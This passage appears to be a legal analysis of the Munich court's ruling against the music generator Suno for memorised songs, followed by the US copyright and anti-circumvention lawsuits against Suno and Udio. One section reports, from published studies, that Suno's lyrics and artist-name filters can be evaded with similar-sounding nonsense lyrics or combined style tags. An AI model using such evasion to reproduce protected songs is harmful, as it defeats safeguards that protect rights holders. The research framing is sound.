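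LG München I called the description of GEMA's prompts "simply false". Only 338 prompts concerned the six songs, and the prompts for each song were identical. Entering the same prompt again doesn't push the model towards the original, because neither the input nor the parameters change. The court distinguished this from repeatedly revising the instructions to steer the music in a particular direction.

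It also rejected the argument about lyrics. Words can influence where the stresses fall and how long a note lasts, but a composer can set the same words to different melodies, at different speeds and in different keys. The style descriptions were too general to narrow down the possible melodies much. A songwriter could enter the words of "Low Tide" and ask for folk music without giving the model any information about which note comes next.

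Suno's objection is still relevant to how often the generator copies songs. Although repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, it gives the tester more chances to get a close match, and choosing the best result makes the generator look more prone to copying than it is. The lyrics and title in the prompt also identify the song the user has in mind. But neither point explains where the melody came from, which was what mattered for memorisation.

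The court used the same reasoning to hold Suno responsible for the outputs. Suno argued that the person who entered the prompt was responsible. The judges answered that Suno had chosen the training data and had designed and trained the model, and that these simple prompts had not determined the music. A user who recreated a song with much more elaborate instructions might be responsible instead.

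### The text-and-data-mining exception

Suno also relied on section 44b of the German Copyright Act, the exception that the Hamburg judges had applied to LAION's image dataset. LG München I agreed with them that it can cover AI training, but divided the process into three phases:

1. A developer collects works and converts them into training data.
2. The developer trains the model on those data.
3. Users enter prompts and the model generates outputs.

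The exception allows the first-phase copies needed to prepare an automated analysis. A song that remains in the finished model is an additional copy from the second phase, and nobody needs it for further analysis. The court therefore held that the exception does not cover memorised songs. It added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works at all.

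If other courts followed the Munich judges' remark, a developer could not safely rely on the exception even after respecting every opt-out. Developers can reduce memorisation, for example by removing duplicates from the training data, but it would be very hard to prove that a model with billions of parameters has memorised nothing.

The court's second reason was that Suno had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher and so lacked the lawful access that the exception requires. The judges distinguished listening on YouTube, which anyone may do, from downloading, which the cipher is meant to prevent. The cipher was still legally effective even though Suno had bypassed it. The judges noted that a law against bypassing such measures would be unnecessary if they had to be impossible to bypass.

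These two reasons were enough, so the court did not have to rely on GEMA's opt-out. The two sides had argued over whether a notice in the legal information on GEMA's website was machine-readable, and whether Suno's software could have been expected to find it. The court also rejected Suno's argument that a developer meets all its copyright obligations by publishing the training summary that the EU's AI Act requires.

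### A German ruling on training in America

The judges applied German law to the model's presence on servers in Germany and to its outputs there. Suno had trained the model in the United States and argued that a German court had no jurisdiction over the part of the claim about training.

LG München I based its jurisdiction on section 131 of the German law on collecting societies, which lets a collecting society bring all its claims against the same infringer before one court that has jurisdiction over any of them. The court held that this includes claims over conduct abroad. Only collecting societies can use the provision, so the songwriter of "Low Tide" could not use it to sue Suno in Munich over its training in the United States.

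Even in a German court, copyright claims follow the law of the country for which the owner seeks protection, so American law governed the copies Suno made for training. Suno argued that those copies were fair use, a defence it is also using in the American lawsuits. GEMA replied that a generator competes with the original songs when it reproduces them. The court ordered Suno to stop making such copies, so the defence failed in this case.

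An American judge does not have to reach the same conclusion. The Munich court acknowledged that a state can normally enforce its judgments in another state only if that state agrees.

### What the court ordered

LG München I prohibited Suno from doing four things with the six works without GEMA's consent:

- copying them in the United States to train a music model
- storing them in a model in Germany, as it had in versions 3.5 and 4
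- communicating them to the public in Germany through the model or the generator
- copying altered versions of them and communicating these to the public, as in the six tracks GEMA submitted

For each violation, Suno faces a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months.

Suno must also tell GEMA how much it used four of the works and how much revenue it earned from them, and pay damages for those four. The court did not set an amount. It found Suno at least negligent, because researchers had described memorisation in language models as early as 2021. The orders on disclosure and damages do not cover the two Alphaville songs, because GEMA had no agreement with their third co-author. The prohibitions still cover those songs, because German law lets a co-author seek an injunction alone.

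The judges also ordered Suno to pay all costs of the proceedings and about €5,050 for GEMA's earlier legal fees. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may publish the orders at Suno's expense in a quarter-page notice in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper.

GEMA lost on one point, its argument that Suno was making the works available on demand, as a streaming service does. The court held that users must be able to get a work when they choose, and GEMA had not shown that every prompt would produce the songs. Producing them could take up to 176 identical prompts. The loss made little practical difference, because the court found that Suno had infringed the broader right of communication to the public.

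After the hearing, Suno wrote that it no longer kept any model parameters on servers in Germany. The court disregarded the statement because it came too late, and added that Suno would have had to sign a binding undertaking, with penalties, to remove the risk of repetition.

The judgment was not final when issued, and the published text does not show whether Suno has appealed. GEMA could enforce the prohibitions in the meantime by providing security of €150,000 for each. The prohibitions refer to what happened in versions 3.5 and 4, so applying them to version 6 could require new evidence that it has also memorised the songs.

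### Suno's filters and how to get around them

Suno told LG München I that a filter reliably blocks copyrighted lyrics entered word for word. It said it also restricts artists' names, producers' signature phrases and audio uploads, removes outputs after complaints, and prohibits infringing use in its terms of service. In September 2026, Suno told the American court that its Covers feature, which makes new versions of uploaded audio, has guardrails to stop people from uploading recordings they don't own the rights to.

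GEMA said that these measures were not yet in place when it sued. The court cited a Reddit post from February 2025 in which a Suno user was surprised to get an error message after entering original lyrics. The post suggests that Suno had recently introduced or tightened the lyrics filter, around a month after GEMA's formal warning of 17 January. The timing doesn't prove that the warning caused the change.

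If the filter works as described, GEMA could not repeat its test today by pasting in the original lyrics. But a filter only checks what users enter, so a user may be able to request the song in another way.

*Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study by Roh, Novack and colleagues, found one such way, which is to replace lyrics with nonsense that sounds similar. The title is the study's substitute for "mom's spaghetti", a phrase from Eminem's "Lose Yourself". If "Low Tide" contained the line "the low tide took my letters", a user might enter "the slow ride shook my sweaters". A filter that compares words would find little in common, but the rhythm, rhyme and many of the sounds are the same.

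The researchers used software to measure similarity in melody, rhythm and harmony, and also asked people to judge the results. According to LG München I, they found Suno particularly prone to producing music very close to the original. Modrzejewski and colleagues explain that the models connect sound patterns smaller than words with memorised songs. This supports GEMA's argument that Suno's safeguards address regurgitation but not memorisation.

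A filter on artists' names has a similar weakness. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), a study of how song generators represent artists, describes earlier work by Coelho, who combined public descriptive tags into prompts for particular artists. The outputs seemed to reproduce those artists' distinctive styles, but the evidence was anecdotal. Copying a style is also different from copying a song, and copyright generally protects only the song.

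### Studies that found little copying

Some tests find few copies. *YuE* (2025) reports a memorisation test that the developers of YuE, an open model that turns lyrics into complete songs, ran on their own model. They gave it the original lyrics and a 30-second audio sample, expecting this to encourage copying, and compared 1,200 generated samples with 1,200 examples from the training data.

Their software turned each piece into a list of numbers that represents mainly its melody, and scored each pair as

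similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a and b are the two lists. A score of 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. The developers looked at the highest 1% of scores and compared them with two other sets of music. The scores were well below those for known cover versions and moderate even beside those for songs that merely shared a genre. They concluded that YuE recombines musical patterns creatively instead of memorising entire training samples.

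This is good evidence that YuE doesn't copy most songs, but it could miss a few copies. The paper's notation suggests that the developers compared every generated sample with every training example, which gives 1.44 million pairs. The highest 1% would then be 14,400 pairs, while only 1,200 pairs match a generated sample with the song that supplied its lyrics. If YuE had closely copied 30 songs, those 30 pairs would hardly change the distribution.

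*Ghost in the Encoder* reports that Roh and colleagues showed the same model, YuE, could reproduce a song when given its exact lyrics. This is compatible with the developers' finding. The developers measured how similar outputs were across a large sample, and a low average doesn't rule out copying of particular songs.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* instead searched for individual copies in the output of a model that generates single instrument or voice tracks. It used each generated track to search the training data and had listeners judge the closest matches. Part of the test gave the model the exact text, accompanying audio, beat and key used in training, because this was most likely to bring out memorised material. The test found one reproduction of a recording in that part and none when it used material held back from training.

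The researchers left some copies out of that count. The system records whose music contributed to each output, and they did not count a reproduction if that record already named the owners of the copied track. They also excluded matches with the accompanying audio that the user had supplied. The result therefore shows that uncredited copies were rare, but not that the model had memorised almost nothing.

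Neither result necessarily applies to Suno, which has a different model and different training data. Modrzejewski and colleagues write that few developers measure memorisation and that YuE is an exception among major releases. They also describe a 2024 study that found more memorisation in audio diffusion models when the training set was smaller. Suno's tens of millions of recordings should therefore reduce memorisation, but a large collection is also more likely to contain the same hit many times, which could increase it.

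## The American lawsuits from June 2024 to December 2026

By 5 December 2026, American courts had not decided whether training a music generator on copyrighted recordings is fair use, the defence that permits some copying without a licence. Suno faced at least seven lawsuits and Udio at least three. The table lists the cases for which at least a rough number of works is known.

| Filed | Plaintiffs | Defendant | Works | Position in early December 2026 |
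|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2024 | Universal, Sony, Warner | Suno | 560 recordings | Warner has settled, the others continue |
| 24 June 2024 | Universal, Sony, Warner | Udio | 333 recordings | Universal and Warner have settled, Sony continues |
| July 2026 | Sony labels | Udio | Thousands of recordings | Undecided |
| 18 September 2026 | Universal, Sony | Suno | 60,202 recordings | Suno has asked for a pause |
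| 21 October 2026 | Reservoir, a music publisher | Suno | 1,050 compositions | Undecided |
| 6 November 2026 | Elvis Presley Enterprises and others | Suno | 859 compositions | Undecided |
| 6 November 2026 | Owners of rights in Eminem's songs | Suno | 269 compositions | Undecided |

### Settlements and the musicians' union

The three big record groups sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York on the same day. Both companies pleaded fair use and copyright misuse, a defence against owners who use a copyright to gain power it doesn't give them. They argued that the lawsuits would fail because of the labels' monopolistic hold on the industry, according to Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Suno, Inc. et al*.

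In late 2025, Warner made licensing deals with Suno and Udio, and Universal made one with Udio, as Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI* reported. Universal is building a licensed music service with Udio but is still suing Suno, and Sony has settled with neither company.

By 9 June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians had sued Warner and Universal. The union alleges that the labels licensed its members' work for AI training without their consent and did not share the settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). If a label owned the recording of "Low Tide", the invented song from the earlier sections, it could license the recording to Suno. Whether the guitarist on the recording got a share would depend on the label's contracts with its musicians, even if a court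 ruled against Suno on fair use.

### Why the record companies sued twice

The number of recordings matters because American law allows a set range of damages for each work, usually $750 to $30,000, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 560 recordings in the first Suno case, the maximum is

560 × $150,000 = $84 million

In May 2026 Universal and Sony asked to raise the number of recordings to 61,026, which would have raised the maximum damages to about $9.2 billion. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion the following month. At the minimum of $750 per recording, Suno would owe about $46 million, so the amount depends heavily on whether a court finds that it acted wilfully.

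Sony made a similar request in New York, asking to expand its case from 333 recordings to more than 30,000, according to Complete Music Update's *Judge should block major label attempts to expand track lists* (2026). Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused around the start of July. He wrote that adding so many works near the end of document discovery, when the two sides exchange documents, would expand the case "dramatically" and delay an answer to the main legal questions (Todd, *Litigator of the Week Runners-Up and Shout-Outs*, 2026).

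Sony then filed a second complaint in New York, against Uncharted Labs, the company that runs Udio (Sony Music Entertainment, 2026). Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* calls the defendant only "an artificial intelligence company" in its summary.

In Massachusetts, Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused on 18 August to add the 61,026 recordings to the case and suggested a separate, related lawsuit. Universal and Sony filed one a month later, over 60,202 recordings. According to PayAuthors, they say they named only 560 in 2024, as examples, because Suno would not disclose what it had trained on. They identified the others after getting access to Suno's training data.

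An exhibit to the new complaint lists the 60,202 recordings. For an artist on a Universal or Sony label, finding a song on that list is much better evidence that Suno trained on it than finding it in The Atlantic's search tool, though the listing is still an allegation.

PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) lists Suno's other defences, including licence, invalid copyright registrations and innocent infringement. A court that finds the infringement innocent can reduce the damages to as little as $200 per work.

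### Suits by musicians and publishers

In August 2026, Saylor also ruled in *Justice v. Suno*, in which independent musicians accuse Suno of downloading their songs from YouTube, training on them and generating substantially similar music. He dismissed a claim under Tennessee's consumer protection law but let the challenged federal claims continue, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026). MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026) reports that Suno had argued the musicians needed to identify the specific outputs that infringed their songs.

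Independent musicians had less success against Udio in New York. In May, Hellerstein dismissed their claim that Udio had prepared derivative works (new works based on existing ones), but let them amend it. He allowed a claim that Udio had bypassed access controls on YouTube and Spotify to proceed, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026).

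The country singer Jason Isbell and several other musicians have proposed a class action against Suno in Massachusetts, which would let them sue on behalf of many others. According to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*, they accuse Suno of exploiting the attributes that identify them as artists and compare it to the Borg, aliens in Star Trek who absorb other beings.

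Reservoir, which sued on 21 October, owns or controls compositions. It cites Suno's admission that it trained on nearly all decent music files on the open internet. It also alleges that Suno bypassed logins and paywalls and removed information identifying the songs' owners, as PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026) describes. Press reports put its claim at about $186 million. That matches the statutory maximum if each composition counts once for infringement, once for circumvention and once for removed ownership information:

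1,050 × ($150,000 + $2,500 + $25,000) ≈ $186.4 million

The owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music also sued Suno in November, according to *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026). The counts of 859 and 269 works come from *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis that Hetzscholdt credits to ChatGPT, so they are less certain than the other numbers in the table. According to the analysis, the 859 include songs by other artists, such as Chubby Checker's "Let's Twist Again". Elvis Presley Enterprises also claims that Suno simulates Presley's voice, which a 2024 Tennessee law protects separately from copyright.

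Publishers can challenge a generator's outputs more easily than record companies can. Under American law, the copyright in a sound recording doesn't cover an imitation made from new sounds, however close, so a record company would probably have no claim over a generated track that copies only the tune. This may be one reason Universal and Sony concentrate on the copies Suno made for training.

### The case against Google

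The independent musicians are suing Google in Illinois over Lyria 3. Google has asked the court to dismiss the case, relying mainly on YouTube's upload licence. No ruling on that request was known by 5 December, and it appears to be still pending.

US IP Law Tracker's *AI Copyright and Trade Secret Litigation Heats Up* describes the musicians' supposed consent as support for fair use, but consent and fair use are different defences. If the YouTube licence covers training, Google doesn't need fair use for those songs; otherwise, it could still argue fair use, as Suno does.

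### Whether the plaintiffs cite The Atlantic's datasets

The Atlantic's four datasets do not appear to play a part in these lawsuits. Saylor and Hellerstein do not mention them in their main orders on YouTube downloads, and neither do the published summaries of the newer complaints. A complaint may still mention the investigation in passing.

A song's presence on LAION's list would add almost nothing to the plaintiffs' evidence. Universal and Sony have searched Suno's actual training data, and Reservoir can quote Suno's own statements. The two November complaints also draw on what Hetzscholdt calls "alleged leaked source code".

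### The four factors of fair use

A judge deciding fair use weighs four factors together: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work.

When courts consider the purpose of a use, they ask whether it is transformative, meaning that it adds something new or has a different purpose. Suno says that any copying took place in a "back-end process" invisible to the public and served to make a new product. The record companies answer that this product makes music that competes with the recordings Suno copied. A generator that makes new songs more clearly adds something new than serves a different purpose, because people may listen to its songs for the same reasons they listen to any others.

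The nature of the work favours the record companies, because copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones. OpenAI, which news publishers are suing, can point to factual articles such as sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics, as PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports. Suno has no similar argument about hit songs. But judges rarely give this factor much weight.

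The amount is less straightforward. Suno copied whole recordings, but judges also consider whether the purpose required this and how much of the work reached the public. OpenAI makes the second argument about news articles. It says the publishers' tests drew out parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each targeted article in that group. If the articles are of similar length, that is

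0.026 × 0.044 ≈ 0.11%

of the text. OpenAI compares its figures with the 16% that experts extracted in the litigation over Google Books, which Google won.

Universal and Sony do not currently claim in their first case that Suno's outputs infringe their recordings, which gives Suno some help on this factor. The publishers' suits may be harder for Suno here if its outputs contain long stretches of their melodies, as the six tracks in the Munich case did.

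The record companies' case on the fourth factor depends on the kind of harm. One kind occurs when a copy replaces the original, for example if people play a generated track instead of "Low Tide" because it has the same tune. Another is the loss of licence fees. Suno now pays Warner for music, which suggests that a market for training licences exists. But the judges in two 2025 cases over books, against Anthropic and Meta, refused to count lost training fees. Counting them would let every owner show harm simply by saying that the user should have paid for the disputed use. In a case over legal summaries the same year, another judge did count harm to a potential market for training data.

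### Market dilution

The record companies also claim a third kind of harm, market dilution. A generator may produce so much music that human musicians lose listeners and income, even if none of the new songs copies an old one.

Judge Vince Chhabria gave this theory its strongest support in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the 2025 case over books. He wrote that an AI model could flood the market with similar works and severely reduce people's incentive to create. According to the law professor Contreras (2026), in *AI Copyright*, Chhabria therefore thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases. Meta still won because the authors who sued had not presented enough evidence of this harm.

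Universal and Sony are trying to supply that evidence for music. In their September complaint, they cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of daily new uploads in July 2026. But uploads are a poor measure of lost income, since many of these tracks have almost no listeners.

Deezer's figures from April suggest that AI music with real listeners made up 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Many services divide a pool of money according to each song's share of streams. If the pool and the total amount of listening stay the same, the effect on someone who earned $1,000 is

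$1,000 × 0.0015 = $1.50 to $1,000 × 0.0045 = $4.50

This loss is small, but it leaves out other markets, such as background music for videos, and the record companies could argue that it will grow. A judge may also consider what would happen if other developers did what Suno did.

One good objection to the theory is that copyright normally doesn't protect anyone against competition from a new work that copies nothing protected. Judge William Alsup took this view in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in 2025, and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well will lead to competing books.

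The other objection is that unlicensed training may not be the cause of musicians' lost income. Suno says it trained its v6 models on music from its partners and user data. If listeners choose v6's songs over human ones, musicians lose the same income whether or not the training was licensed. This objection fails if, as the record companies allege, v6 still depends on what the older models learned from their recordings.

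Suno wants evidence from Apple to answer the dilution claim. *Apple fights Suno deposition demand ahead of December 1 hearing* (Boles, 2026) reports that Suno wants an Apple witness to testify on four subjects, including whether Apple Music could operate without the Universal and Sony catalogues. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to make Apple sit for a deposition* (2026) reports that Suno also asked about streaming fraud and told the court that Apple's evidence bears on both market harm and copyright misuse.

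If Apple needs those catalogues, AI songs are probably not good substitutes for them, which would weaken the dilution claim. Apple's need would also show how much bargaining power the two companies have, which could help Suno's misuse defence. Apple, which is not a party to the case, objected that the topics were irrelevant and too broad. A magistrate judge in California was due to hear the objection on 1 December, but no outcome was known by 5 December.

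### Rulings on books and legal summaries

The rulings in other media since 2025 give each side something to use:

| Case | Material | Fair use outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Summaries of court decisions | Not fair use (February 2025), upheld on appeal (September 2026) |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Books | Training was fair use, but building a library from pirated copies was not (June 2025) |
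| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Books | Fair use on the evidence presented (June 2025) |

*Bartz* supports Suno's position on training. Alsup called the use "spectacularly" transformative because the output of Claude, Anthropic's language model, did not resemble the authors' books. The record companies say their case is different because Suno's outputs compete with the recordings, but the authors also complained of competition and Claude can also write stories, which weakens the distinction.

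The same ruling helps Suno much less on the question of how it got the recordings. Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic's pirated library as fair use, and Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion in September 2025. Unlike Anthropic, which downloaded books from a pirate archive, Suno took recordings from a site where anyone may listen to them. But a judge could still treat unauthorised downloads separately from the training that followed.

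The *Ross* case produced the first American appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' summaries to develop a legal search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the appeals judges called it an "ordinary copyright case" about training a competing product.

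In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) treats this as a warning to developers of generative AI. Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The emphasis on competition helps the record companies, but Ross built a search tool, whereas Suno's system generates new works. The decision also does not bind the courts in Massachusetts or New York.

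Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision, especially its treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Merger is a serious issue for a one-sentence summary of a court's ruling, but it hardly matters for songs, which composers and performers can write and record in many ways.

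A closer comparison may be the California case in which music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. A judge's remarks at a hearing are a weak guide to the ruling, and the case concerns lyrics, not recordings.

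### Why downloading is a separate question

Even if Suno wins on fair use, it could still lose over how it got the music. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement. Section 1201 instead prohibits bypassing certain technical measures, whether or not the copying that follows is lawful. The rule depends on what the measure controls:

| Type of measure | Bypassing it | Supplying tools to bypass it |
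|---|---|---|
| Access control | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Copy control | Not prohibited by section 1201 | Prohibited |

If YouTube's rolling cipher is only a copy control, Suno did not violate section 1201 by bypassing it. The download would then raise an ordinary question of copyright infringement, and fair use may be a defense. If the cipher is an access control, bypassing it without permission may be unlawful in itself.

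The record companies argued in their *Record co response to Udio motion to dismiss* (2025) that the purpose of the circumvention does not matter. Courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must show a link between circumvention and infringement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). If judges require that link, a ruling that training is fair use could also help Suno against the section 1201 claim.

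Damages under section 1201 are much lower, at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. At one act per recording, the maximum for the 60,202 recordings would be about $151 million, a sixtieth of the maximum for wilful infringement.

### Access or copying

Suno says the cipher can't control access because anyone can listen to the recordings on YouTube for free. Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025) reported that Suno accused the labels of confusing "accessing" songs with "copying" them. Udio made the same argument in New York.

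Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, drew three principles from earlier cases:

- **A measure can control access even if many people have it.** Film studios encrypted their DVDs, and anyone with a licensed player could watch them. A company that decrypted the discs with other software still circumvented an access control.
- **A measure doesn't control access if there is another open route.** A printer maker used an authentication step to protect its software, but buyers could read the same software directly from the printer's memory. The court compared this to locking the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.
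- **Using the authorised route without permission isn't circumvention.** One company entered a website with a password issued to someone else. It had no right to do so, but it had not bypassed the password system.

The first principle, applied to "Low Tide", favours the record companies if YouTube's player has to decipher the hidden address before it can play the song. The player would then be like a licensed DVD player. Saylor thought this was a reasonable inference and rejected Suno's point about free listening. He wrote that, on Suno's reasoning, encryption on DVDs would stop being an access control if studios gave away a player with every disc.

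Saylor also saw no open route to the recordings other than YouTube's player, so the printer case did not help Suno. But the password case may help if yt-dlp, the program Suno used, gets the address with a key that YouTube issues. Saylor left that technical question for later.

*Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Hellerstein, 2026) had let Sony's similar claim against Udio continue in April. Hellerstein was more cautious than Saylor and said the complaint did not explain the cipher well enough for him to classify it. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports that another New York judge has since refused to dismiss a suit accusing the video company Runway of scraping YouTube. At this stage judges assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so these rulings do not establish that anyone broke the law.

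The main disagreement is over what "access to the work" means. YouTube lets everyone hear the song, so the cipher only hinders copying if access means hearing it, but if access means reaching the audio file, the cipher blocks everything except YouTube's player. The judge in *Reddit v. SerpApi* classified another measure as an access control because it blocked people from reaching content but did not limit what they did with it afterwards. Under that test, the cipher looks more like a copy control, since listeners can hear the song but can't easily keep it. The record companies argue that one measure can be both.

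The Munich court did not have to choose, because under German law it was enough that the cipher is meant to prevent downloading.

An appeal court in New York has been considering the same cipher in a case between Yout, a stream-ripping service, and the Recording Industry Association of America. The association says Yout confuses the right to watch a stream with the right to download a copy, according to Van der Sar (2025), in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*. The two music companies filed a *Brief for Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2025) in the case. A ruling would bind Hellerstein in the Udio cases, but Saylor could choose whether to follow it. No decision had appeared by early December 2026.

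### Why no ruling came in summer 2026

On 9 June 2026 Tech Times predicted a "pivotal" fair use ruling that summer in the Suno and Udio cases. The forecast was out of date by then. In the first Suno case, the deadline for dispositive motions, which ask a judge to decide all or part of a case without a trial, has moved several times:

| Schedule as of | Deadline for dispositive motions |
|---|---|
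| December 2025 | 14 August 2026 |
| March 2026 | 8 January 2027 |
| Early August 2026 | April 2027 |
| 30 October 2026 | 22 June 2027 |

The first date comes from *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, and may have started the idea of a summer ruling. The same blog's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026) announced the January date three months before the Tech Times article. Even under the December 2025 schedule, 14 August was only the deadline for filing the motions. Each side would then have needed time to respond, and Saylor would have needed time to decide.

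Under the October order, the two sides had until 20 November to gather facts on the section 1201 claim, and their first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027. A fair use ruling in this case is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

The Udio case could produce a ruling on fair use sooner. Document production was due to end on 25 August 2026, and both sides were expected to ask for a ruling afterwards, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*.

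On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the second lawsuit until he rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno argues that both cases involve the same claims and defences, and says it is preserving the relevant data. In April, the judge in the lyrics case had denied Anthropic an indefinite pause of the publishers' second suit, according to the *Concord Music v. Anthropic Stay Order* (2026). Suno has a better chance than Anthropic had, because Saylor wrote in August that he could pause a parallel case until the fair use ruling. No decision on Suno's request had been reported by 5 December.
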